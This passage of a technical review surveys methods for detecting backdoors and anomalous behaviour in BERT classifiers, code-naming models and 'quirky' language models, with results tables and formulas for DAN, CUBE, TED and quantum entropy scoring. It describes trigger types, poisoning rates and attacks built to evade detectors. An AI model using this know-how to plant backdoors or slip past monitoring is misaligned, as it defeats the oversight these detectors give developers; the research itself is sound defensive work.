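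On the incorrect programs, none of these methods did better than the simple baselines. The model predicted the test results poorly, with an AUROC of 77%, so its activations may not have contained enough information about whether a program was correct. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods or the datasets caused the poor results.

Even this benchmark leaves out some hard cases. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues removed validation examples in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have been positive without it. These examples made up half of the data they generated. Like triggered prompts that get a normal reply, they contain a possible cause of a false result that did not affect the outcome. The reported AUROC does not measure how a detector would score them.

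## Do the detectors still work on text classifiers, where labels remain?

A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, like a chat model, but assigns each text to one of a few classes, like an image classifier. A class-conditional detector can therefore still use the labels, and the user can check whether a backdoor worked by comparing the output with the attacker's target class. If a detector fails on a text classifier, free-text output can't be the reason.

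The tests in this section date from 2018 to 2024. Most use BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. In the classifier tests, the attackers planted label-flip backdoors with four types of trigger:

- a rare word such as "cf" or "mn", inserted at a random position;
- a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie;
- a sentence structure, for which the attacker rewrites the text to open with a subordinate clause;
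- a style, for which the attacker rewrites the text to sound like the Bible.

### Clusters within each label

Activation clustering's early success on film reviews came from an easy test. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate positive from negative reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the negative class. K-means clustering of the last hidden layer's activations then separated them from the clean reviews without error.

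Clusters of text are also easy to inspect. The large cluster held 4,798 reviews, with "bad" and "dull" among its typical words. The small one held 479, and its typical words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. A network trained without the small cluster classified 95% of that cluster's reviews as positive.

A made-up word in a fixed position is about as conspicuous as a trigger can be. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested a related filter, CUBE, on all four types of trigger. CUBE trains a model on the suspect data, takes the last hidden state for each text and compresses it to ten dimensions. It then groups the texts with a density-based method that needs no preset number of clusters, so it doesn't have to split a clean class in two as k-means does. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest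 cluster and discards everything else, and the user trains a new model on what remains.

Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of each training set and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's class. Each table cell gives this rate with no defence, then with CUBE, and then, in brackets, with a perfect filter that removes exactly the poisoned texts.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News topics |
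|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 15.9% (12.3%) | 99.8% → 100% (7.8%) | 100% → 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Sentence | 100% → 24.0% (15.4%) | 100% → 5.0% (8.0%) | 100% → 0.6% (0.5%) |
| Syntax | 86.1% → 45.6% (32.5%) | 98.2% → 10.5% (7.7%) | 98.1% → 5.7% (5.0%) |
| Style | 77.3% → 22.4% (29.0%) | 70.4% → 5.9% (3.8%) | 82.2% → 4.7% (5.0%) |

A perfect filter doesn't bring the rate to zero, because even a classifier with no backdoor assigns some of the altered texts to the attacker's class. CUBE came within nine points of the perfect filter in ten of the twelve tests. It failed completely on the rare-word trigger in the hate-speech data, where the poisoned texts presumably stayed in the largest cluster.

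With the syntax and style triggers, CUBE also reduced accuracy on clean news stories to about 87.5%, compared with 91% for the perfect filter. Because it keeps only one cluster per label, it probably discarded legitimate stories that formed smaller clusters of their own.

### Distances at every layer

CUBE and activation clustering need the poisoned training data, but a user who downloads a finished classifier has only a trusted set. The Mahalanobis detector was built for this situation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied it to BERT almost unchanged in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, scoring the vector of the opening marker at each of the 12 layers.

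The table shows the AUROC at four layers for six attacks on a film review classifier. The last four attacks also use rare words but plant the backdoor in more elaborate ways.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.47% | 93.25% | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Sentence | 49.96% | 89.72% | 99.65% | 75.21% |
| Backdoor designed to survive further training | 50.57% | 99.23% | 97.77% | 51.79% |
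| Backdoor planted layer by layer | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.25% | 86.20% |
| Only the trigger word's input vector changed | 99.93% | 99.94% | 99.84% | 78.61% |
| Same, without data from the task | 54.21% | 99.01% | 99.85% | 78.51% |

Poisoned and clean texts separate almost perfectly at some layer in every case, so the central finding from images held, but the best layer was different. For handwritten digits, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had found that the last hidden layer alone gave the best results. In BERT, the last layer is worse than layer 9 for all six attacks, and for one of them it is close to chance. This is probably because the last layer mostly represents the class the model has chosen. A triggered text therefore has activations much like those of clean texts in the attacker's target class, and its distance to the nearest class mean is small.

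Because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, Chen, Yang and colleagues combine all the layers in a score they call DAN. If $M_i(x)$ is the squared distance at layer $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance on clean texts, the score is

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They fit the Gaussians to 80% of the clean texts and compute $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ from the other 20%, since distances on the fitting data would be too small.

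To test the design, they set the threshold to flag 5% of clean validation texts and averaged the results over four of the attacks. DAN missed 0.8% of poisoned texts, compared with 23% when it used only layer 6 and 70% when it used only layer 12. It missed 8% when it averaged over layers instead of taking the maximum, mostly because the backdoor designed to survive further training shows up clearly in only some layers.

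Across all six attacks, DAN missed 0.5% of poisoned texts on short film reviews, 3.1% on long ones and 9.5% on Twitter posts. These figures cover only texts that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class, so they exclude texts whose triggers failed. When Chen, Yang and colleagues trained backdoors to keep poisoned activations close to clean ones, DAN still caught between 89.8% and 100% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attack. The training reduced the distances overall, but the poisoned texts still stood out in at least one layer. DAN was less reliable on DeBERTa, a newer model, where it missed 45% of texts with the sentence trigger.

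### Rewritten texts

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only words and sentences as triggers. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, added syntax and style. They also proposed a simpler score that ignores both classes and correlations. For each of the $d$ activations at each of the $L$ layers, they record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on clean texts. The anomaly score of a new text is the share of its activations $r_i$ that fall more than three standard deviations from the mean:

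$$s(x) = \frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{i=1}^{Ld} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i-\mu_i| > 3\sigma_i\,\big]$$

(Yi and colleagues count the activations inside the range and treat a low count as suspicious, which gives the same ranking.)

BERT-base has 12 layers of 768 activations, or 9,216. If they were independent and Gaussian, a normal text would have about 25 outside the range, give or take 5. A trigger that shifted 100 of them by four standard deviations would push about 84 more outside, which is easy to detect, but one that shifted a single activation by 30 standard deviations would add only one to the count. The score therefore works best when a backdoor disturbs many activations.

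Yi and colleagues compared this count with DAN and with a text version of STRIP, which replaces words at random and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four datasets.

| Trigger | STRIP | DAN | Count of unusual activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 53.5% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Sentence | 51.7% | 76.7% | 97.8% |
| Style | 51.7% | 90.7% | 96.1% |
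| Syntax | 50.7% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

STRIP, which worked on several image backdoors, performs close to chance on text classifiers. Chen, Yang and colleagues explain that replacing words at random is as likely to remove a lone trigger word as any other word. In a few of their tests, though, STRIP caught nearly all poisoned texts.

DAN did much worse in Yi and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. On short film reviews with a rare-word trigger, Chen, Yang and colleagues reported that it missed no triggered reviews, while Yi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 70.4%. Yi and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of measuring distances in high-dimensional spaces, but both papers used the same model, and so the same number of dimensions.

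A shortage of clean texts could account for the difference. The version of this dataset that Cui and colleagues describe has 872 validation reviews. DAN would therefore fit its covariance matrix to about 700 vectors of 768 activations each, too few for the matrix to be inverted without a correction. DAN averaged 72% on this dataset and about 91% on each of the other three, which fits that explanation. The explanation would also require Chen, Yang and colleagues to have had more clean reviews. The count needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation, which a few hundred texts are enough to estimate.

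Detectors are known to struggle with subtle triggers on images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean activations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. On text, syntax and style triggers caused a much milder version of this problem. The count lost about six points on syntax and less than two on style, while DAN did better on both than on inserted words and sentences.

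However, a style trigger is not "subtle" in the same sense as a one-pixel trigger, which leaves the rest of the picture untouched. It contains no suspicious word, but the attacker has to rewrite the entire text. Cui and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the altered film reviews were to the originals, on a scale where 100 means identical. Reviews with a rare word added scored 93, those with the syntax trigger 66 and those with the style trigger 59. A detector could flag biblical-sounding film reviews simply because the trusted set has none. One could run the same test on a classifier without a backdoor to find out how much of the AUROC comes from the rewriting alone.

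Another experiment by Yi and colleagues offers some evidence that the unusual activations contribute to the backdoor itself. They learned a narrow normal range for each activation and moved any value outside it to the nearest edge. Accuracy on triggered texts then averaged 73.7%, compared with 85.1% for classifiers that had never had a backdoor. If the unusual activations were only a side effect of odd wording, moving them would not have restored so many correct answers. The repair worked less well against style and syntax triggers. With the style trigger on short film reviews, the classifier still assigned 58% of triggered texts to the attacker's class.

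### Following an input's neighbours

Like the original Mahalanobis detector, DAN ignores which class the model chooses, so it can miss a stop sign that has ordinary stop-sign activations but ends up in the speed-limit class. A method called TED (topological evolution dynamics) uses the model's output to deal with this. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, designed it for images. It works as follows:

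1. The user stores the activations of $m$ clean inputs from each of the $c$ classes.
2. For a new input, the model predicts a class.
3. At every layer $l$, the detector sorts all $c \times m$ stored inputs by their distance from the new one and finds the closest one that belongs to the predicted class. Its position in the list is the rank $K_l$.
4. The ranks $K_1, \dots, K_N$ from all $N$ layers form a short description of the input. An outlier detector based on principal components, fitted to the ranks of clean inputs, flags descriptions that don't fit the usual pattern.

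For an ordinary speed limit sign, some other speed limit sign is close by at every layer, so the ranks stay low. A stop sign with a sticker starts out among other stop signs, so the closest speed limit sign might rank 150th in an early layer, 40th in a middle one and first at the end. A rank means the same thing at every layer, so ranks also avoid the scaling problem that DAN handles by standardising its distances.

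Mo and colleagues tested TED on a difficult image backdoor whose trigger differs for every picture and works only on pictures from one class. TED caught all the triggered pictures in three datasets while flagging about 5% of clean ones. They compared TED with Beatrix, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. Beatrix multiplies pairs of features, and higher powers of those features, within a layer and learns the normal range of these products for each class. It had reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 91.1% on backdoors with varying triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

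On the new attack, Beatrix flagged 47% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 63% of the traffic signs that contained a trigger but came from a class the trigger doesn't affect. TED flagged 4% and 1%. Beatrix was evidently responding to the trigger itself, and TED to the change of class that the trigger causes. A detector meant to flag a different internal process should leave these inputs unflagged, as TED mostly did.

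Mo and colleagues' text test was smaller and did not include Beatrix. They attacked BERT classifiers of toxic Twitter posts with the two backdoors that change only a trigger word's input vector. They also recorded the ranks of several neighbours per layer instead of one. With two classes, half of the stored posts belong to the predicted class, so the closest one will usually rank near the top even by chance. TED's AUROC averaged 92.9% and 95.4% on the two attacks. It caught 92% and 94.5% of triggered posts but also flagged about 20% of clean ones, four times the rate on images.

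Their comparison with DAN on these attacks is unreliable. Mo and colleagues list a false-alarm rate of 30.09% for DAN on the first attack, but Chen, Yang and colleagues report 30.09% as the share of poisoned posts that DAN missed and 6.58% as its false-alarm rate. The two rates are also swapped for the second attack and for STRIP. Under the original definitions, DAN caught 70% of poisoned posts with few false alarms and TED caught 92% with many, so the numbers don't show which is better at a common threshold.

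*TED-LaST* (2025) reports that an attacker who knows about TED can distort the neighbour relations it depends on. *TED++* (2025) is a version for users with very few clean examples, and ranks inputs relative to a tube-shaped region around the clean activations. TED also uses the predicted class to decide which neighbours count, and a model that writes free text doesn't produce one.

### From labels to output sequences

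Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, studied models that read the body of a function and generate a name for it one token at a time, instead of choosing a class label. The triggers were pieces of code that never run, either the same lines every time or lines drawn at random from a small grammar. One type of backdoor made the model output the name "create entry" for every input with a trigger. The other put the word "new" in front of the correct name, so the attacker's output varied with the input.

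They used spectral signatures, which normally search for poison under one label at a time, and had to change three things.

The data had no labels to group it by, so they scored the whole training set together. The direction of greatest variation may then reflect ordinary differences between programs instead of the poison.

**The number of directions.** They used the ten directions of greatest variation in place of one. If $V$ holds these directions as rows, and $R(x_i)$ and $\bar R$ are an input's activations and their average, the outlier score is

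$$s(x_i) = \big\|(R(x_i)-\bar R)V^\top\big\|_2$$

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used more directions because inserted code changes the activations in more ways than a few altered pixels do. Using more directions also improves the chance that one of them points towards the poison when others reflect harmless variety. But each harmless direction adds noise, and in their tests adding directions did not always help.

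An image classifier has an obvious last layer to take activations from, but these models have an encoder that reads a function's code and a decoder that writes its name. The detectors were tested on the encoder's output, which is one vector per function, and separately on the context vectors, which are weighted combinations of the encoder's vectors that the decoder uses for each output token. For the context vectors, a function's score was the highest score of any of its output tokens.

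The table shows the share of poisoned functions that the filter removed when 5% of a Java dataset was poisoned. One model reads the code as a sequence of tokens and the other as paths through its syntax tree.

| Inserted code, attacker's output | Token model, encoder output | Token model, context vectors | Tree model, encoder output | Tree model, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code, fixed name | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
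| Random code, fixed name | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |
| Fixed code, "new" added | 48.2% | 99.8% | 12.9% | 96.7% |
| Random code, "new" added | 98.6% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 93.0% |

Poison can therefore stand out without labels, even when the attacker's output varies, but only in the right activations. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the failure on the tree model's encoder output to the fact that this output is a plain average over all the paths. This suggests that averaging dilutes the poison's signal there, as it does when averaging over tokens. A defender who doesn't know where the poison is can't easily tell which column of the table applies.

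The poisoning rate was also high, at 5%, or about 25,000 of the nearly 490,000 training functions. At 1%, the filter removed less than 4% of the poison from the token model's Java data when the inserted code was random, whichever activations the filter used. Removing most of the poison did not always disable the backdoor. For the tree model with random code and a fixed name, the filter removed 96% of the poison, but after retraining the trigger still worked on 31.6% of test functions.

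## Do the detectors work on quirky language models?

A quirky model's answer does not show which rule it used, so a detector has to pick up a change in how the model reaches its answer. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the first quirky models and ran most of the tests on them.

### The original test

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced twelve datasets, each with its own way for Bob to go wrong.

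| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero |
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Yes if the first name is right |
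| Science | Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Is this product review positive? | Positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation, such as "not" |
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | Is this result correct? | True if it is the right result with one added to the first digit |

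Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset to produce 96 quirky models. They also ranked the questions by difficulty. For example, they ranked sums as harder when the smaller number was larger, and questions about cities as harder when the city was smaller.

The trusted set contained only Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector then had to separate Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates situations where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The test also penalises a detector that flags everything unfamiliar, because Alice's hard questions are unfamiliar too.

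Their detector scored the outputs of probes rather than the activations themselves. At each layer, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the correct answer from the activations, using only Alice's easy prompts. For each prompt, they listed the probes' outputs, one per layer, and computed the list's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. Mistral 7B, one of the models, has 32 layers, so its list has 32 entries, and a few thousand prompts are plenty for estimating the covariance.

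The list shows how the answer changes across the network's layers. Probes in the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even on Bob's prompts, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. A wrong answer on one of Bob's prompts may therefore come with an unusual combination of earlier and later probe outputs.

With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 95% over eleven datasets. This average excludes the population dataset because its easy questions all had the same answer. Detection was close to perfect on most datasets but weaker on capitals, science and authors, where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob. Detection performance did not vary significantly between models.

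Conflict between layers cannot fully explain these results. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and a detector with an AUROC near 100% must also flag most of the prompts where it does.

### Were the detectors recognising names?

Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob. EleutherAI pointed out in a first update on later work that a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the name. The name affects the activations, so a detector could recognise it without direct access to the text.

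The team therefore created 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned the model on all 32 so that it would learn which names call for the faulty rule. The trusted set used four Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

The probe-based detector did significantly worse with the extra names. EleutherAI had expected it to cope, since a good probe for the correct answer should ignore the name. When Johnston and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations, the extra names also made detection worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except modular addition, where the sums wrap around at 113.

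Some of the original 95% therefore came from recognising names. The published averages do not show how much, because the original average covers eight models and the later ones cover different models and detectors.

### Scoring effects on the answer

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B on the datasets with more names. They tested detectors on residual stream activations and on estimates of how much parts of the model affect its answer.

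Activation patching measures such an effect directly by replacing one internal activation and rerunning the rest of the model to see how the output changes. Both models have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so patching each head would take 1,024 reruns per prompt.

Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, so that one gradient calculation covers all the heads. Let $a_h$ be the output of head $h$ on a prompt, $\bar a_h$ its average output, and $m$ the margin between the scores for "Yes" and "No". The estimated effect of replacing the head's output with its average is

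$$e_h = (\bar a_h - a_h)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

Attribution patching is an approximation, and it can give a small effect for a head that matters. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways it produces significant false negatives.

Johnston and colleagues scored the 32 effects at each layer with the same methods they used for activations. They also tried a version called probe shift, which estimates effects on a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

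### The quantum entropy score

Their best detector was offline, meaning that it also uses the unlabelled test inputs as a batch. They adapted it from the defence against poisoned training images in *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021).

Spectral signatures, the older filter by Tran and colleagues, searches for poison along the direction in which the activations vary most. Hayase and colleagues found that this direction often reflects ordinary variation among clean images, while the poison lies in a direction with much less variance. When they poisoned CIFAR-10 with 250 images that each had one altered pixel, the trigger worked on 89% of test images. After filtering and retraining, it still worked on 88% with spectral signatures, but on only 0.1% with SPECTRE.

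SPECTRE first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean data vary equally in every direction. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean data, the whitened activations are

$$\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Clean data now have a variance of 1 in every direction, so a direction with a much higher variance probably contains poison. SPECTRE has no trusted set, so it estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the contaminated data with a method that limits the influence of outliers.

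The next step is to decide how much weight each direction should get. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the whitened batch along its $j$-th principal component, with $\lambda_1$ the largest. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, choose weights $p_j$ that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\alpha\sum_j p_j\lambda_j \;-\; \sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

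The first term favours the directions with the most variance. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal. Setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to $e^{\alpha\lambda_j}$. (The full problem chooses a matrix instead of a list of weights, and its entropy term is the entropy used in quantum physics, hence the name.)

Hayase and colleagues rescale the exponent so that it depends on how each direction's excess variance compares with the largest excess. If $y_j$ is an input's whitened coordinate along component $j$, its score is

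$$\tau = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, y_j^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_1-1}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0$, all weights are equal and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. With a very large $\alpha$, only the direction with the most excess variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of one with no excess. In a test with 250 poisoned images and two trigger pixels, $\alpha=4$ missed 30 poisoned images. Equal weights missed 69, and using only the top direction missed 97.

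For quirky models, Johnston and colleagues whiten the test activations with the mean and covariance of the trusted set, so they do not need the outlier-resistant estimate. They also treat all test prompts as one batch, so they do not need class labels. SPECTRE needs them because it searches for the class under attack one label at a time. EleutherAI credits Erik Jenner with this version of SPECTRE for quirky models.

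Using a batch of test prompts can make anomalies much easier to detect. For example, suppose trusted activations vary independently in 4,096 directions, and half of the test prompts are anomalies that shift one of these directions by 10 standard deviations. The shift adds 100 to an anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance, but this distance has a standard deviation of about 90 among normal prompts, so a lot of anomalies look normal. With $\alpha=4$, the shifted direction counts 55 times as much as each of the others. Before division by the sum of the weights, an anomaly scores about 5,460 higher than a normal prompt on average, while normal prompts' scores have a standard deviation of only about 120.

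This advantage depends on the anomalies sharing a direction. If each shifted the activations in a different direction, no single direction would have much excess variance. The anomalies must also be common enough to affect the variance of the batch. In the example, they raise the variance along their direction from 1 to 26. If only one prompt in a hundred were anomalous, the variance would rise only to about 2, which could be hard to distinguish from chance variation in the other directions. Quirky models suit the method because Bob always follows the same rule and his prompts make up a large part of the test.

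### Results on the two models

The table shows the average AUROC across datasets, after combining each detector's scores from different layers.

| What the detector scores | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Activations | Likelihood ratio (offline) | 82.8% | Not reported |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
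| Effects of attention heads | Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% | 65.2% |

The likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted prompts with one fitted to the test prompts. It uses the same batch as quantum entropy but barely beats the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so access to a batch does not by itself guarantee a large improvement.

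These averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table compares the average of all online detectors with quantum entropy.

| Dataset | Mistral, online average | Llama, online average | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 90.9% | 49.4% | 100% | 53.8% |
| Hemisphere | 80.4% | 52.4% | 100% | 62.2% |
| Inference | 73.6% | 52.9% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
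| Sentiment | 48.8% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Science | 52.4% | 41.5% | 63.7% | 38.6% |
| Arithmetic | 86.4% to 96.2% | 89.0% to 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

The best online detector reached at least 97.6% on every arithmetic dataset, and usually 100%. On each of the other datasets, the online detectors averaged close to or below chance for Llama. Quantum entropy helped most on sentiment, where it detected nearly all of Mistral's anomalies while the online detectors averaged slightly below chance.

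Quantum entropy also worked when Bob's answer was right. On Mistral, its AUROC was 92.6% when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 96.4% when they would give different answers.

The headline averages need some correction because they include cases that Johnston and colleagues say they excluded. In these cases, science and hemisphere on Llama and modular addition on Mistral, the model had not learned to treat the characters differently. Without science and hemisphere, quantum entropy on Llama averages 86.2% instead of 79.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance averages 81.6% instead of 74.1%. Without modular addition, Mistral's quantum entropy average falls only from 93.6% to 92.8%.

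The correction narrows the gap between Mistral and Llama, but mainly because arithmetic makes up more of Llama's corrected average. Across population, inference and sentiment, quantum entropy averages 93.0% for Mistral and 63.3% for Llama.

The sources also give different averages for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. The first update from EleutherAI lists 87.1%, the highest of any online detector, while the later paper lists 81.6%. The averages for quantum entropy and the local outlier factor are the same in both. With the lower figure, the Mahalanobis distance falls behind the local outlier factor. The paper does not explain the change, so the order of these two detectors on Mistral is uncertain.

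The sources also differ on what data the offline detectors used. The paper and the first update describe a batch of unlabelled test prompts, but a second update from EleutherAI, which reports the Llama results, says the detectors had access to easy prompts from both characters. If the team ran the Llama tests that way, the quantum entropy results for the two models are not directly comparable.

### What the other features added

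EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that no method based on attribution patching consistently beat methods that use only activations. But the methods detected different anomalies. On Mistral's inference dataset, the Mahalanobis distance scored 56.8% on activations and 90.8% on the effects of attention heads.

Combining activations and effects did not improve the average AUROC. When the team joined them into one list before scoring, the AUROC on the inference dataset fell to 46.8%, probably because the thousands of activations outweighed the 32 effects. Scoring them separately and averaging the two scores gave 90.9% on that dataset, but the mean across all datasets was 84.3%, lower than with activations alone.

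The results may be mixed partly because the detectors looked only at attention heads. EleutherAI also compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the character's name and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the answer. On several datasets, a connection between two MLPs in late layers had a large effect. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and a method that patches only heads would miss this connection. The comparison requires known examples of Bob's prompts, so it can help explain why a detector fails but is not itself a detector.

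The team also tried two other ways of representing Llama's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. The team hoped Bob's rule would activate features that Alice's prompts never did, so the detector counted the active features that had not appeared in the trusted set. Its average AUROC was 73.7%, almost the same as the 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

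A normalising flow is a reversible function that learns to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one, so it might capture structure that a single Gaussian misses. The Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations also averaged 73.7%, and using the flow's probabilities as the score gave only 58.1%.

EleutherAI trained both on the base model, before it was fine-tuned to be quirky, so they may have represented the effects of fine-tuning poorly. The low score for the flow's own probabilities suggests that, after fine-tuning, the activations no longer followed the distribution the flow had learned.

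The count of new features correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance on activations, and the local outlier factor correlated with it at 0.97. For the local outlier factor on head effects, the correlation was only 0.60. This suggests that finding a different kind of evidence would help more than describing normal activations better.

### How far apart are Alice and Bob?

To see why detection failed, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two characters' test activations were at each layer. If $\mu^{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu^{\text{Bob}}$ are the mean activations for each group and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together, the separation is

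$$S = \frac{\big\|\mu^{\text{Alice}}-\mu^{\text{Bob}}\big\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

They report that no detector performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and that few performed badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was Science, where detection was poor despite high separation.

These thresholds are low. With equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's prompts, the difference between their means accounts for $S/4$ of the total variance, so detectors usually worked when it accounted for at least 2.5% of the variance and failed when it accounted for less than 0.25%.

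A detector could in principle succeed at even lower separation, because the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which trusted activations barely vary, while $S$ compares the shift with the total variance. EleutherAI saw fairly good detection despite low separation in a few cases in Mistral, at particular layers on the population, addition and subtraction tasks.

Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits the detectors' worse results on Llama. But saying that the groups are close together is largely another way of saying that they are hard to tell apart, and it doesn't explain why they are closer in Llama. A defender also cannot compute $S$ without already knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no such labels, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in separation.

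### Was Llama simply less quirky?

Llama may have been hard to test because it had not learned Bob's rules well. EleutherAI found that Llama answered less confidently than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets, and that it also gave more weight to the correct answer on Bob's prompts.

To measure this, they compared the model's loss on each character's labels. Let $L_A(b)$ be the average loss on Bob's labels when the prompt names an Alice-like character, and define the other three losses in the same way. A model that has learned both roles has a positive value of

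$$q = \min\big\{\,L_A(b)-L_A(a),\;\; L_B(a)-L_B(b)\,\big\}$$

For Llama, $q$ was below zero on science, inference and hemisphere, which means at least one character did not behave as intended. Llama may have shown little anomalous behaviour on these three datasets, so poor detection there is weak evidence against the detectors.

Llama did learn to treat the characters differently on population and sentiment. On population, every online detector still scored between 47% and 58%, and quantum entropy scored 53.8%. On sentiment, the Mahalanobis distance scored 54.1%, but probe shift with the local outlier factor scored 74.1%, and quantum entropy scored 78.9%.

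Weak quirks therefore explain only some of Llama's results. On Mistral, by contrast, the detectors did well on modular addition even though the model had not learned the quirk well. How differently a model answers is also a poor predictor of how far apart its activations are. When EleutherAI applied the separation measure to the model's output scores, the resulting separation explained only 18% of the variation in the activations' separation, even after averaging over layers.

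Because Llama is the more capable model, Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility that anomalies are harder to detect in better models, but they note that two models cannot establish a trend. Such a trend would also contradict Bai and colleagues, who found that harmful requests were easier to detect in larger models.

### When easy and hard questions have different answers

Two datasets made the step from easy to hard questions much larger than intended. On population, the easiest questions concern the largest cities, so the correct answer is always yes. The hardest concern the smallest cities, so the correct answer is always no. On science, according to Johnston and colleagues, more than 99% of the easy questions have the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false". (The first update from EleutherAI puts both figures at over 95%.)

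The trusted set then contains almost no examples of the answer Alice gives in the test. Her normal prompts may look anomalous only because the model is about to output "No". Bob sometimes answers "Yes" to a hard question because his rule is wrong, which could make his prompts look more like the trusted ones than Alice's do. This may be why several detectors scored well below chance on science, including the Mahalanobis distance on Llama, which scored 36.5%.

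A class-conditional detector that treated "Yes" and "No" as classes would not solve the problem, because it would have too few trusted examples of one class, or none.

But the imbalance alone cannot explain why detection failed on Llama's population dataset, because Mistral had the same imbalance on population and quantum entropy still separated its two groups perfectly. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's middle-layer activations, the largest principal component separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated easy questions from hard ones.

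Sentiment is a cleaner case because its answers shift much less. In plots of activations from Mistral's middle layers, EleutherAI could see groups for true and false answers, and partly for whether Alice and Bob would agree, but not for which character was in the prompt. A later layer separated the characters only slightly. These plots show only a few dimensions, and the success of quantum entropy on this dataset suggests that the characters differed elsewhere in the activations.

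### Why did probes work better on sleeper agents?

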